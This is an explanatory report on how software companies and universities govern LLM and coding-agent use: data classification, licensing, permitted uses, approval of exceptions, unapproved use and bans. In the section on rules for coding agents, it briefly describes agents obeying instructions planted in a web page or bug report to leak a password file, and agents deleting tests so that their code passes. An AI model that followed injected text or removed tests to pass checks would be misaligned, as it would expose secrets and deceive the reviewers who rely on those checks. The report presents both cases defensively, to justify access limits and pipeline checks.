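# Policies, training and support for responsible use of large language models in software companies and universities

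## What companies and universities are trying to govern

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns patterns from huge collections of text and code and produces new text or code in response to a written request. Programmers use LLMs to write code, explain other people's code, find errors and comment on colleagues' changes. OpenAI brought LLMs to a mass public with ChatGPT in November 2022, and software companies and universities have been working out rules for them since. A company has to decide which tools its staff may use and what they may type into them. A university has to decide the same for students whose programs count towards a degree, but it also has to assess those students, and a program written by an LLM gives an examiner little evidence about the student who submitted it.

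### What the tools do

How much a rule has to cover depends on how much a tool does before a person looks at the result. With a chat tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini, the developer types a question or pastes in code, reads the answer and copies over whatever seems useful. A coding assistant works inside the code editor. It suggests the next few lines as the developer types, or explains and rewrites code on request, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

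A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a reported bug. It searches the project's files, changes several of them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It often then opens a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that other people can inspect before anyone merges it. Claude Code, Codex and Devin are agents. Product names don't reliably distinguish agents from assistants. GitHub Copilot began as an assistant and now includes an agent, so a company that approved "Copilot" some years ago may have approved more than it intended.

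*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of the repairs people make after merging agents' pull requests, cites a description of this change as a move from humans writing software with an agent's help to agents writing software that humans review. Managers and teachers then have less to supervise while the code is being written and much more to check afterwards.

Surveys suggest that professional use is close to universal. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by the toolmaker JetBrains, reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly from May to July 2026, and 68% used them daily. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which summarises 30,903 responses from 169 countries to the yearly survey by the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them every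 day. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see its survey, and JetBrains reweights its answers partly to correct for familiarity with its own products. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a lower estimate, based on traces in the code of more than 120,000 repositories, that 22% to 29% had adopted agents by February 2026. That estimate counts projects, many of which may have few active developers, so it and the survey figures can both be right.

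Developers also set their own limits on AI use. In the Stack Overflow results, 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, 61% to debug, and only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Among respondents, 48% trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

Students have adopted AI at least as widely, though not always for code. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025. Across all subjects, 95% used AI in some way, 94% had used it to help with assessed work, and 17% had used it to write computer code. Using AI for code was more common in the college course covered by *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), in which 18 pairs of students built software with agents. Before the assignment, 70% of the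 33 survey respondents already used AI for programming at least daily. Agents accounted for 795 of the 1,051 commits (saved sets of changes) in the pairs' projects.

### The risks, and who bears them

The most familiar risk is that confidential data leaves the organisation. Whatever a person types into a chat tool goes to the provider's servers, unless the organisation runs the model itself. A developer who pastes customer records into a personal ChatGPT account to find a formatting error has given those records to another company. Samsung engineers did the same with source code in 2023, and Samsung then banned such tools. Agents make this harder to control because they open files that nobody individually chose to share with them.

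Ownership and licensing are less clear. An LLM can reproduce stretches of the public code it was trained on, and some open-source licences require anyone who distributes such code to publish the source of the program that contains it. A company could breach one of these licences by shipping a closed-source product with a routine that an assistant copied almost word for word. The company also may not own the rest of what the model wrote, because copyright in many countries depends on a human author.

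Code can also be wrong or unsafe. An agent might build an order page that passes every test but lets a customer read other people's orders by changing a number in the web address. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), accuracy and security remain developers' top two concerns about agents at work, but the share who strongly agree that accuracy is a barrier fell from 57% to 47% in a year, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%.

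Developers who leave all debugging to an agent for a year may not notice they have lost the skill until the agent cannot explain a failure and they no longer know where to look. In *Is This Code Mine?*, 61% of students believed they could write instructions that lead an agent to the result they want, but only 36% believed they could judge whether its code was correct, and 55% did not believe they could debug an error without help. These figures suggest where skills may be weak, but they are students' opinions of themselves after a single assignment. They do not establish that AI caused the weakness, since beginners were bad at debugging long before there were agents.

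The last risk is specific to universities. A student can submit a program that an agent produced in minutes and get the same mark as a classmate who spent the weekend on it. For *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed 1,201 undergraduates at Dartmouth College in the United States, along with a national sample of 1,003. Most of the Dartmouth students thought cheating with AI was making graded take-home work unfair, and many felt pressure to use AI on such work to keep up.

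Companies and universities will rank these risks differently because they want different things from the same code. A company wants working software. If an agent writes a correct and secure module in an hour, the company has what it paid for, and it worries about skill mainly because somebody must still be able to check the next module. A leak or a security hole, however, loses it customers. In a university, a student's program is usually worthless once it has been marked. The student wrote it to practise and to show the examiner what they had learned, and even a perfect program serves neither purpose if an agent wrote it. So a company may sensibly require a tool that a first-year course forbids. Employers also have more control, because they issue the laptops and accounts and can dismiss people, while students mostly work on their own machines with whatever account they like.

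Universities are also employers, and their position is close to a company's when they handle research code or student records. Within teaching, one rule will not fit every course. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that students' views of AI's value and harm varied widely by discipline.

### The measures, and how common they are

Organisations use a fairly small set of measures. They usually start with a usage policy, which sets rules on who may use which AI tools, for what, and with what data. The questionnaire used in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of privacy and ChatGPT at work, lists typical restrictions, such as a limit on how confidential a document may be. Organisations also license tools or clear them under stated conditions, in the hope of reducing unapproved use (also called shadow AI). Training aims to build AI literacy, the knowledge needed to use the tools competently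 and recognise their errors. Code review, in which someone other than the author inspects a change before it is merged, catches some problems that the other measures miss. Universities also redesign assessment and set course rules, which often require disclosure (a statement that the student used AI, and for what).

The best single count of these measures in software work comes from *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Only the 132 respondents (65%) who said their organisation supported the use of generative AI in software work were asked what that support consisted of. The headline shares, such as 81% for tool access, are therefore shares of those 132. If the other 72 have none of these things, the share of all respondents with tool access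 is about 52%, and the other shares fall in the same proportion.

| Form of support | Share of the 132 with support | Share of all 204, if the other 72 have none |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 81% | 52% |
| Customised tools, or tools built into the work environment | 51% | 33% |
| Training | 45% | 29% |
| Published policies and guidelines | 41% | 27% |
| Dedicated AI experts | 21% | 14% |
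| Tracked objectives and targets | 19% | 12% |

The right-hand column probably understates how common policies are, because staff at a firm that forbids AI would hardly call that policy support. About a tenth of the 38 non-users who gave a reason cited restrictions from regulation or their organisation. Even so, it is fairly clear that firms buy the tool before they teach people to use it or write down what it is for, and that very few check whether it is doing what they wanted.

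In organisations with more than 2,500 employees, 84% of respondents had some support, compared with 25% in those with ten or fewer. Among respondents with support, the share receiving training rose from 24% in the smallest firms to 59% in the largest. The smallest group had only 16 people, so its percentages are based on very few answers. Giray and colleagues also recruited through their own networks and LinkedIn, and their sample describes individuals more reliably than it describes companies.

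More recent figures suggest that written guidance is spreading, at least among the largest companies. Dunham (2026), in *Companies are scaling AI. Do employees know how to use it?*, reports a KPMG survey of 314 leaders at US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more. It found that 55% of organisations were developing role-specific guidelines for working with agents, up from 21% a year earlier. Dunham also cites a Gallup finding from May 2026 that only 25% of US employees had heard a clear plan for AI from their organisation. The two surveys cover different groups of companies, and a guideline for agents is narrower than a plan for AI. Still, it is common for staff not to know about their company's policies.

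UK universities, by contrast, seem to have changed assessment first, which fits what they have most to lose. In Stephenson and Armstrong's full report on the Higher Education Policy Institute's *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026*, 65% of students said that assessment had changed significantly in response to AI, and 48% felt that teaching staff were helping them to develop AI skills. In the institute's web summary of the survey, 38% said that their institution provides AI tools.

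### Evidence and outcomes

Most of the evidence on these measures is opinion. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reviews 35 surveys of professionals and students who use coding assistants, and Giray and colleagues add another. About 95% of the AI users in their sample believed that the tools saved them time, yet 58% of those who answered the question on measurement used no objective metric. Opinions also change quickly. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools did not get worse in that time, so perhaps expectations rose or different people answered.

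In Giray and colleagues' sample, 74% of the people who used AI tools had support from their organisation, while 71% of those who did not use them had none. Support may well lead people to use the tools, but developers who were already keen on them may also have persuaded their employers to buy licences. Very small firms had both less AI use and less support, so firm size may explain some of the pattern. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

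A before-and-after comparison follows the same people or teams across a change. This removes some of the differences between firms, but not the effects of other changes during the same period. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Codex at work rose from 3% to 16% between January and the middle of 2026. A company that ran a Codex course in February and counted users in July would have seen a large rise even without the course. People also drop out. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) had 158 developers in its first round and could match only 95 of them in the second.

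A randomised trial lets chance decide who gets a measure, so researchers can attribute later differences to it. Giray and colleagues cite two well-known trials. In one, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a standard programming task 55.8% faster than those without it. In the other, AI slowed experienced developers down because prompting, waiting and reviewing took time. The tools in both trials are now out of date. More importantly, both trials tested the tools, and a manager who wants to know whether a policy or training course works needs a trial of that policy or course.

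The choice of outcome also matters. Use is the easiest outcome to record. Compliance, meaning whether people follow the rules, is among the hardest, because those who break a rule have good reason to hide it. *Between Policy and Practice* (2026), a study of three organisations, found that staff used private accounts for work despite the rules, and Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon's students reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. A team can work faster but produce lower-quality code, for example by merging more pull requests and then spending the next month fixing them. For learning, the outcome is what students can do later without the tool. Homework marks are unsuitable because they now rise whenever the model improves. Researchers usually express learning outcomes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, so that they can compare results from different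 exams.

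## Writing a company policy on data, tools and permitted uses

A rule such as "use only approved tools" means little until the company has decided which data staff may enter into each tool, and that depends on which data would cause harm if it left the company. So it is easier to start with the data, then choose how the company will get its model, and only then list permitted and forbidden uses. After that, the company needs people to approve exceptions, a format that staff will read, and a date for revising the policy.

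*LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (Khojah, Mohamad and Erlenhov, 2026) gives the fullest account of how companies write these policies. The researchers interviewed one manager at each of 11 organisations, for 30 to 60 minutes. Eight managers worked in Sweden and one each in Switzerland, India and the Netherlands. Their employers ranged from tiny firms to large aviation and car companies, and the study gives them invented names such as AeroCo.

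The researchers interviewed managers who could make or influence decisions about chatbots, so their answers are good evidence of why a company adopted a rule. They are weak evidence of what developers do, because a manager learns of a breach only if someone notices it or admits to it. No one measured whether a policy had prevented a leak.

Almost all the managers worried that engineers would accidentally paste intellectual property or customer data into a prompt. They also feared fines and lost customers. The head of EduCo had seen junior staff trust the chatbot's answers too readily. Company size and industry shaped how strict the rules were. Some very small firms that relied heavily on open-source code had no formal policy and trusted staff to use any chatbot, while large or heavily regulated firms went as far as blocking AI tools.

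### Classifying the data

A data classification sorts a company's data into a few levels according to the harm that disclosure would cause. Companies that follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, usually have one already. Three of the 11 companies fell back on ISO/IEC 27001 because they had no standard specific to chatbots. The manager at SysManCo described labelling data as public, internal, confidential or critical. Once data is labelled this way, the author of an AI policy only has to add which tools may receive data at each level.

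GitLab, which sells a platform for storing, testing and releasing code, publishes its own data classification scheme. Green data is public, and yellow data is ordinary internal material such as vendor contracts. Orange covers personal data, GitLab's intellectual property and unpublished financial figures. Red covers the private material that customers keep on the platform, and GitLab warns that exposing it could, in the worst case, end the business. A password takes the class of whatever it protects, and a system that holds several kinds of data takes the highest class among them. The second rule matters to developers because log files nearly always contain several kinds of data.

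The company's own source code is harder to classify. The team lead at AeroCo, an aviation company, said its value lay in its source code, so it kept the code secret. The technical director at EyeCo, which makes eye-tracking technology, was comfortable letting the coding tool Cursor index much of the code base, because the tool works better with more context. Khojah and colleagues attribute the difference to what each firm considers its intellectual property. For some companies, that is data they have collected or bought, and the code matters less. A company can decide how to treat its code by asking what a competitor would need to copy its product. The answer may differ between code for a login page and code for a pricing algorithm.

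Every manager treated customer data as sensitive, and the law limits what a company may do with it when it concerns people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, which includes an order number if the company can trace it to a buyer. A company that has an AI provider process personal data on its behalf needs a contract, usually called a data processing agreement, that requires the provider to act only on the company's instructions. A provider that trains its own models on the data is using it for its own purposes. The company must also share only the data the task requires. The GDPR does not forbid sending customer records to an LLM, but it is very hard to see how an employee could do so lawfully through a personal account.

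Several managers also mentioned the EU AI Act. Its labelling duty falls mainly on AI providers and on organisations that publish deepfakes or certain texts of public interest, and it has little effect on code inside a product. Khojah and colleagues describe the duty too broadly, as requiring developers to label LLM-generated content.

### Choosing how the company gets its model

Khojah and colleagues distinguish four situations, each with its own emphasis in the policy.

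| Situation | Companies, of 11 | Emphasis of the policy | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use in development | 3 | Which tasks staff may and may not give a chatbot | Keeps LLM output out of safety-critical code |
| Unlicensed commercial model | 4 | Which data staff may share | Costs nothing and needs no purchase |
| Enterprise licence | 7 | Which chatbots staff may use, and with what settings | Gives some control without the cost of hosting |
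| Self-hosted open model | 3 | Who checks that the output is correct | Keeps prompts on the company's own servers |

The counts add up to more than 11 because the situations overlap. "No use in development" limits the tasks a model can be used for, while the other three are ways of obtaining a model. AeroCo, for example, hosts its own model but does not allow its use for coding.

The companies that banned development use, two aviation firms and a car maker, allowed chatbots for tasks such as writing e-mails. Companies in this position prefer to host the chatbot themselves or buy one that gives them access to employees' prompts, so that they can check compliance. They do not actively monitor the prompts but want to have them if a question arises.

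All four firms that used unlicensed models were medium-sized or smaller. Their policies focus on data because providers often use conversations from free subscriptions to train later models. Restricting data can also rule out some tasks. Developers who may not share production code cannot ask the chatbot to repair or restructure it, though they can still ask it to write new code.

Policies at companies with an enterprise licence focus more on the account and its settings. Staff may use only the chatbots the company provides, often have to log in through an internal portal, and must switch off the option that lets the provider train on their input.

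A company that hosts its own model can build some rules into the system. AeroCo's chatbot has separate environments for different security clearances, and developers use one that blocks document uploads. Managers at companies that host their own models put more stress on checking the output, because open models wrote weaker code than the best closed ones. That gap has since narrowed to a matter of months. These companies also have to pay for the machines and the people who run them.

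A team at Defra, the UK government's environment department, notes that some AI tools can access their models through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock. A company that already keeps its data with that cloud provider may avoid adding another supplier.

A paid individual plan may not have the same data protections as a company plan. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training its models on the prompts, suggestions and code snippets of people with Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). The change does not apply to Copilot Business and Enterprise. A developer who uses a personal Pro plan in a private repository can therefore supply training data. A policy that approves "GitHub Copilot" without naming the plan allows this use as well as the use of company accounts.

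Opting out through a privacy checkbox also gives weaker legal protection than a contract clause in which the vendor promises to retain no data, according to *Legal & Compliance*, part of the software house Software Mansion's guide to coding agents. A user can forget to set the checkbox, and a vendor can change what it does.

The contract also determines who is liable for problems with the output. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 documents that govern nine coding tools and found that providers generally gave users the rights to the output and left them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its liability to $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. OpenAI protects enterprise customers against some claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant filtering, citation or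 safety features. The policy should therefore require administrators to leave those features on, because the company may otherwise lose this protection.

### Permitted and forbidden uses

Once a company knows what data and tools it has, it can decide which data can go into each tool. GitLab's *AI tool selection*, a guide for its support staff, lists each tool with the highest class of data it may receive. GitLab clears its own assistant, Duo, for red data but the web version of Claude only for orange data, which is less sensitive, so support staff must remove customer data before using Claude. They may use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a competing product, only for narrow purposes such as studying competitors.

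A matrix like this answers most questions in seconds, but its entries need to be written carefully. GitLab marks the search tool Glean as safe for customer data but approves it only for orange data, and GitLab classifies the data customers store on its platform as red. A conscientious engineer could conclude either that Glean is allowed for that data or that it isn't.

Agile Lab's *Responsible AI Usage Policy* sets different rules depending on who owns the data. Agile Lab is an Italian software consultancy, so much of what its engineers handle belongs to clients. They may put a client's data, documents or code into an external AI tool only if the client has consented in writing and Agile Lab's IT department supplied the tool. They may also use only company-supplied tools for Agile Lab's own proprietary code. For now, staff may use approved personal subscriptions for material that is neither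 confidential nor proprietary. At the testing consultancy in the interview study, chatbot use likewise depended on the customer.

Oxide, which makes server computers, relies far more on its employees' judgement than on lists of rules. It ranks five values, with responsibility first and urgency last, and applies them to reading, writing, debugging and programming with LLMs. Engineers may use LLMs freely for throwaway code but need to take more care the closer the code is to the shipped product. Nobody has to use an LLM. Staff who upload a document to a hosted model must make sure the provider will not train on it. Principles like these go out of date slowly and suit a firm of experienced engineers, but they are less help to a new employee who wants to know whether a particular log may go into a particular tool. Oxide keeps its practical details in a separate internal document.

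Whichever form it takes, the list should cover the tools people use. One company in *Between Policy and Practice* had clear rules for GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot but none specifically for ChatGPT, the most frequently used tool across the paper's three organisations. A default rule for unlisted tools closes that gap. Agile Lab, for example, requires staff to get authorisation before using them.

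None of the 11 companies that Khojah and colleagues interviewed had decided what happens to an employee who breaks the policy, or how to keep copyrighted material out of AI output. Interviewees said this was because neither problem had come up yet. A short policy can deal with both. GitLab can dismiss employees who break its general rules on computers and data. Agile Lab tells staff to treat AI output like third-party code and check it for licensing problems.

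### Rules for coding agents

A chatbot policy can focus on what people paste, but a policy for coding agents must also cover what the agents do, because they may change shared systems before anyone looks. GitLab (2026) argues that engineering leaders now have to ask what an agent may do and how they can prove what it did. Neither the four situations in the interview study nor Agile Lab's policy addresses these questions. Agile Lab supplies GitHub Copilot, which now includes an agent, but the company's rules deal with uploads and data retention and set no limits on commands, passwords or changes to live systems.

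*AI Agent Use Policy* (2025), from the software company Convictional, defines an autonomous action as any change an agent makes to a system without the user's explicit approval of that action. Staff may use agents to write, review and debug code. They may not let an agent contact customers or act on production systems without human review of each action. They also may not let an agent send messages in their name or bypass security controls.

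Convictional also forbids autonomous agents from having both access to passwords and the ability to write to the public internet in the same session. Agents can follow instructions in text they read, so a web page or bug report might contain a line telling the agent to post the contents of a password file online. An agent with only one of the two abilities could not do this.

GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* puts more weight on automatic checks. It describes five levels of autonomy, from suggestions as the developer types to agents that do nearly everything while people set the architecture and the quality bar. It says a repository should not move beyond the first level until its tests, documentation, review practice and automatic checks meet a set standard. Teams list off-limits files, such as database changes, in a file that agents read at the start of a session. GitLab does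 not rely on such instructions alone and advises teams to put rules into the build pipeline, the automatic checks that code must pass before it is merged. One suggested check fails if the number of tests has fallen, because agents sometimes delete a test to make their code pass.

A person who approves each step can catch a mistake nobody foresaw, but someone who gets fifty requests a day will soon approve them without reading. Automatic checks are consistent, but they catch only what somebody thought to test for, and they run after the agent has read the files and sent parts of them to the model. Both safeguards work better if the agent has little access. An agent without the production password cannot damage the production database, whatever it reads or misunderstands. The policy should therefore state which agents staff may use and which folders, passwords and network connections those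 agents may have.

The company remains responsible for an agent's actions. Treude found that providers' terms treat an agent's behaviour as the user's own, regardless of how much it did unsupervised. Convictional passes this responsibility on to its employees by making each of them responsible for everything an agent does on their behalf. This is fair only if employees have the time and skill to review the work.

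### Who approves exceptions

Employees will sometimes want a tool that is not on the approved list, or have a good reason to use data that the rules exclude, so some policies include a way to request approval. At Convictional, the chief executive approves new tools by e-mail, and employees may start experimenting if they have waited more than 24 hours for an answer. At Agile Lab, the IT department answers requests within five working days and keeps a central record. Staff there may not use the tool on internal material until they have written approval.

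The 24-hour default keeps a busy executive from blocking people, and it is reasonable for a trial on made-up data. It would be unsafe for a tool that reads the whole code base, because an unanswered request would count as permission to disclose the code. Agile Lab's wait is long for a developer with a bug to fix today, but it leaves a record of who approved what. A company could combine the two approaches by letting silence permit tests without confidential data and requiring an answer for everything else.

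Whoever approves an exception to the data rules needs to understand the data. At GitLab, the owner of each type of data approves exceptions, and this is generally the business owner of the system that holds it. Moving red data to another system also needs approval from the privacy and security teams. GitLab's *Enterprise AI* describes one team that deals with security, legal and privacy reviewers for all AI tools, so that each department does not have to negotiate separately. A firm of ten people can manage with one named person and a deputy.

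ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, offers a structure for these duties. The standard, published as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide AI or only use it. According to Davies in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a company seeking certification needs an AI policy, defined roles, assessments of risks and of effects on people (including foreseeable misuse), internal audits and regular management reviews. It must also agree responsibilities with its suppliers.

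Davies also points out that the standard gives little detail and does not replace compliance with the law. A company that adopts it must still decide whether staff may enter customer logs into Claude. The standard shares its structure with ISO/IEC 27001, so a firm certified for information security can extend its existing audits and reviews. For a small firm with no certificate, the standard's list of duties is probably more useful than certification.

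### Format and enforcement

Three of the 11 managers had a formal policy document. Most companies passed on the rules only by word of mouth, e-mail or announcement, often as a one-line instruction not to share confidential information. Managers at smaller firms said that this worked without causing misunderstandings. EduCo's chief executive attributed this to small teams and direct communication. Drafting a formal policy also takes legal help that small firms often lack. Two of the large companies used their own lawyers or hired consultants.

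Developers tend to overlook a policy stored on an intranet, so two companies made staff read theirs in the chatbot before getting access. This takes little effort and puts the rules where people need them. It does not work for agents that developers start from the command line, where the equivalent is locked default settings and a short file in the repository.

The companies relied on either technical barriers or trust to enforce their policies. ITServeCo forbids outside chatbots and blocks them with a firewall, though a firewall doesn't stop developers from using chatbots on their phones. Other firms encouraged experiments and paid for special subscriptions. AutoCo and AeroCo offered safer alternatives but didn't promote them, largely because of the cost. Khojah and colleagues conclude that barriers are easier to enforce but may hold back innovation or drive people to workarounds, while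 softer methods depend on culture and cooperation.

Training was the most common method. Managers generally thought it more effective than pointing staff to a document, though none had compared the two. ITServeCo repeats its sessions every six months for new employees and juniors and adapts them to each role, so testers work through examples with acceptance criteria and user stories.

### Setting a date for revision

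Convictional reviews its policy every quarter and Agile Lab every six months. These intervals are short for company policy but can still be too long. GitHub announced a change to Copilot's data use on 25 March 2026, and it took effect 30 days later. A firm on a six-month schedule that had reviewed its policy in February might not have looked again until August.

Details about the data terms of AI plans can go out of date quickly. Agile Lab's table of AI plans lists Claude's free and Pro plans as not training on user data by default, which stopped being reliable when Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025. The table also lists a data processing agreement for Claude Pro, but according to the notes beneath it, Plus and Pro plans carry no legal guarantees.

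A company should review its policy on a set date and also whenever a vendor changes its terms, a new feature lets an assistant act by itself, or a security incident occurs. GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* uses the company's public list of vendors that process customer data to identify changes, and provides for switching vendors if one no longer meets GitLab's commitments. Someone must be responsible for tracking these changes, because people rarely read terms of service unless it is their job.

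A company needs staff to report incidents. Convictional asks them to send an e-mail within 24 hours of an agent's unexpected or harmful action and promises not to penalise anyone who reports in good faith. A company should also date each change to its policy. Convictional's policy has an effective date of February 2025 but approves Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in 2026, so an employee cannot tell from the page when that permission began.

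### One log in four situations

Suppose a developer at an online shop maintains a function that calculates delivery charges, and it crashes on about one order in three hundred. The log contains the error message, the line where the crash happened, and the names, addresses and order numbers of the affected customers.

To find the fault, a model needs the error message, the function and an input that triggers the crash, but not the customers' identities. If an empty postcode causes the crash, an invented order with an empty postcode will reproduce it. This is safer than deleting the names from the real log, because an address or order number can still identify a customer. If the developer does not yet know which field is at fault, a short script that compares failing orders with successful ones on the company's own systems will often identify it without showing the records to any model.

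If the company does not allow chatbots in development, the developer may not give a chatbot the log or the function, even if the chatbot runs on the company's own servers. The developer debugs by hand or asks a colleague. The developer may still use a chatbot to help write an e-mail telling the support team about the delay.

The developer may not paste the log into an unlicensed commercial model. Whether they may paste the function depends on how the company has classified its code. A firm like EyeCo could let the developer paste the function with an invented order. A firm that guards its code would allow only the error message, or a small example written from scratch that fails in the same way.

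With an enterprise licence, the developer may normally share the function in the approved tool, but the licence does not automatically cover the log. GitLab's rules would allow customer data in Duo but not in Claude. GitLab's *Handling data as a Support Engineer* tells staff never to move data to a system with a lower classification and warns about copying logs into Slack. Agile Lab would also want the client's written consent. For the shop, the developer may enter the log only if the provider has signed a data processing agreement, the company has cleared the tool for customer data, and an invented order would not be enough for the task.

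With a self-hosted model, the records can stay inside the company, so the developer may enter the log if the company has approved the server for customer data and the developer is allowed to see the log. At AeroCo, the developer could not upload the file at all. The GDPR still applies inside the company, and a saved conversation creates another copy of the customers' addresses that someone has to protect and delete. The developer should also test the suggested fix on more than the one failing order, because a self-hosted model may be weaker than a commercial one.

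An agent complicates this because nobody has to paste the log. When the developer asks it to fix the crash, the agent searches the project folder, finds the log and sends its contents to the model. GitLab allows support engineers to copy red data to their work laptops for an active customer case, provided they record it and delete it when the case closes. That permission does not cover an agent on the same laptop that sends what it reads to a model approved only for orange data. GitLab's internal tool for investigating customers' diagnostic files handles red data locally but may pass only orange data to the search service connected to it. The shop's simplest protection is to stop writing customer details to the log, or to keep logs where the agent cannot open them, before anyone uses the agent.

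## Getting the rules followed and the tools used

After a company writes its policy, its developers still choose every day between the approved assistant, a personal ChatGPT account and doing the job by hand. Employers want staff to keep company data out of tools that might leak it, and most also want them to use the tools the company pays for. These aims can conflict, because rules strict enough to scare staff away from unapproved tools may also discourage them from using the approved ones.

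An employer can forbid a tool, block it on the company network, supply an approved alternative, encourage people to use the alternative, or set a target for how much they use it. The managers in the study by Khojah and colleagues relied on both technical barriers and trust, but none had measured whether either worked. Better evidence of what works comes from the people the rules apply to.

### Unapproved use

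For *Between Policy and Practice*, Michael Neumann's team interviewed 17 people at three German organisations between March and May 2025 and read the organisations' internal guidelines. The interviewees were six developers, three product owners (who decide what a team builds) and eight coaches (who help teams organise their work). The organisations' names are invented. Dinoco is a large car maker with a software site of about 450 people, Gray Matter Technologies (GMT) builds software for clients and has about 150 employees, and Insight Inc. is a consultancy of eight.

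Dinoco and GMT had both licensed GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Copilot. Neither had approved ChatGPT, but people at both used it for work. GMT had done most of what the previous section recommends. It kept an official list of approved tools, required management approval for additions and had an internal expert group to check them. ChatGPT was still its most used AI tool. At Dinoco, developers did not have the compliance department's approval to use ChatGPT, so they had an informal understanding that they used it in their "private time", though this did not change where their prompts were sent.

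Although Insight Inc. licensed ChatGPT, some of its staff occasionally went back to private accounts for sensitive topics to keep that data separate. An employer who assumes people use private accounts out of laziness would miss this reason.

The interviews give several other reasons. Staff at GMT had to find out for themselves whether the company had approved a model, and request an assessment if it hadn't. GMT also required two authorised people to check AI-generated content and approve it by e-mail before anyone used it, which Neumann's team considered unworkable. A developer who accepts thirty suggestions in a morning would need sixty approvals. Some firms' data-protection rules kept staff from putting real work into the licensed tools, so the tools were of little help with it. GMT's policy promised at least two training sessions a year, but interviewees either had not heard of them or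 said that they only explained the guideline.

The study does not count how many people broke the rules. Coaches and product owners used ChatGPT often and developers used it less, which suggests that much of the unapproved use involved e-mails, feature descriptions and workshop plans rather than source code. Such texts can also be confidential. Interviewees may have played down what they did, since they were describing it to strangers on a recorded call.

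Lichtenberg (2026), in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, cites a 2025 MIT study in which employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without approval. This figure does not show how many employees do so, because a few people are enough for a company to be counted. If one employee in fifty used a personal account this way, a firm of 200 would have about a 98% chance of employing at least one of them.

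Some people who use an unapproved tool do not know they are breaking a rule. *Using AI at work* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which six in ten respondents said their employer had no AI guidelines or that they were unsure whether it had any. A clear message might be enough to fix this, while a firewall is a poor remedy.

Staff also have a reason to hide AI use that the company permits. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report, knowing whether the employee had used AI but without judging the quality of the work. Employees who had not used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had. The researchers found the same pattern at workplaces that encourage AI. Supervisors may mind AI use less in code, which they can test, than in a written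 report. Even so, employers who ask staff to declare their AI use should expect some not to, and any count based on these declarations will be too low.

### Bans and blocks

A ban works through the threat of punishment, and Samsung's is the best-known example. In March 2023 its chip division began to let engineers use ChatGPT. According to Korean press reports, within weeks engineers had entered confidential source code and the transcript of an internal meeting. Bloomberg reported in May that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks. The company also told staff not to enter company information into these tools on their own devices, and warned that they could be fired for breaking the rules.

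Samsung described the ban as temporary while it prepared a secure alternative, and that November it presented its own model, Gauss, for tasks such as writing e-mails and code. Samsung's experience explains why companies ban chatbots, but it isn't evidence that bans work, because the company would have no record of an engineer asking a chatbot a question on a phone at home.

Blocking a forbidden tool makes it harder to reach. The best evidence on blocks comes from Italy, where the data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block at the end of the month. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries before and after the block, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

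Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared while the block was still in force and followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of the block, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to publish a release, a packaged version of a program for others to download. Only about 2.4% of these users published one on an average day, so the fall was about 1.2 percentage points. Other measures of their activity showed no clear change, and the gap in releases had closed by the third working day.

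The authors attributed the dip to time spent getting around the block. Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day, then fell back over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose about 9%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion about output. They used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on either side of the block. Overall they found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output, though Italian users closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Users with newer accounts were about two percentage points more likely to produce something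 on a given day, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been giving less experienced programmers faulty answers. Some articles still cite the earlier paper's estimate of a 50% fall in Italian output, which the pair have withdrawn in favour of the newer results.

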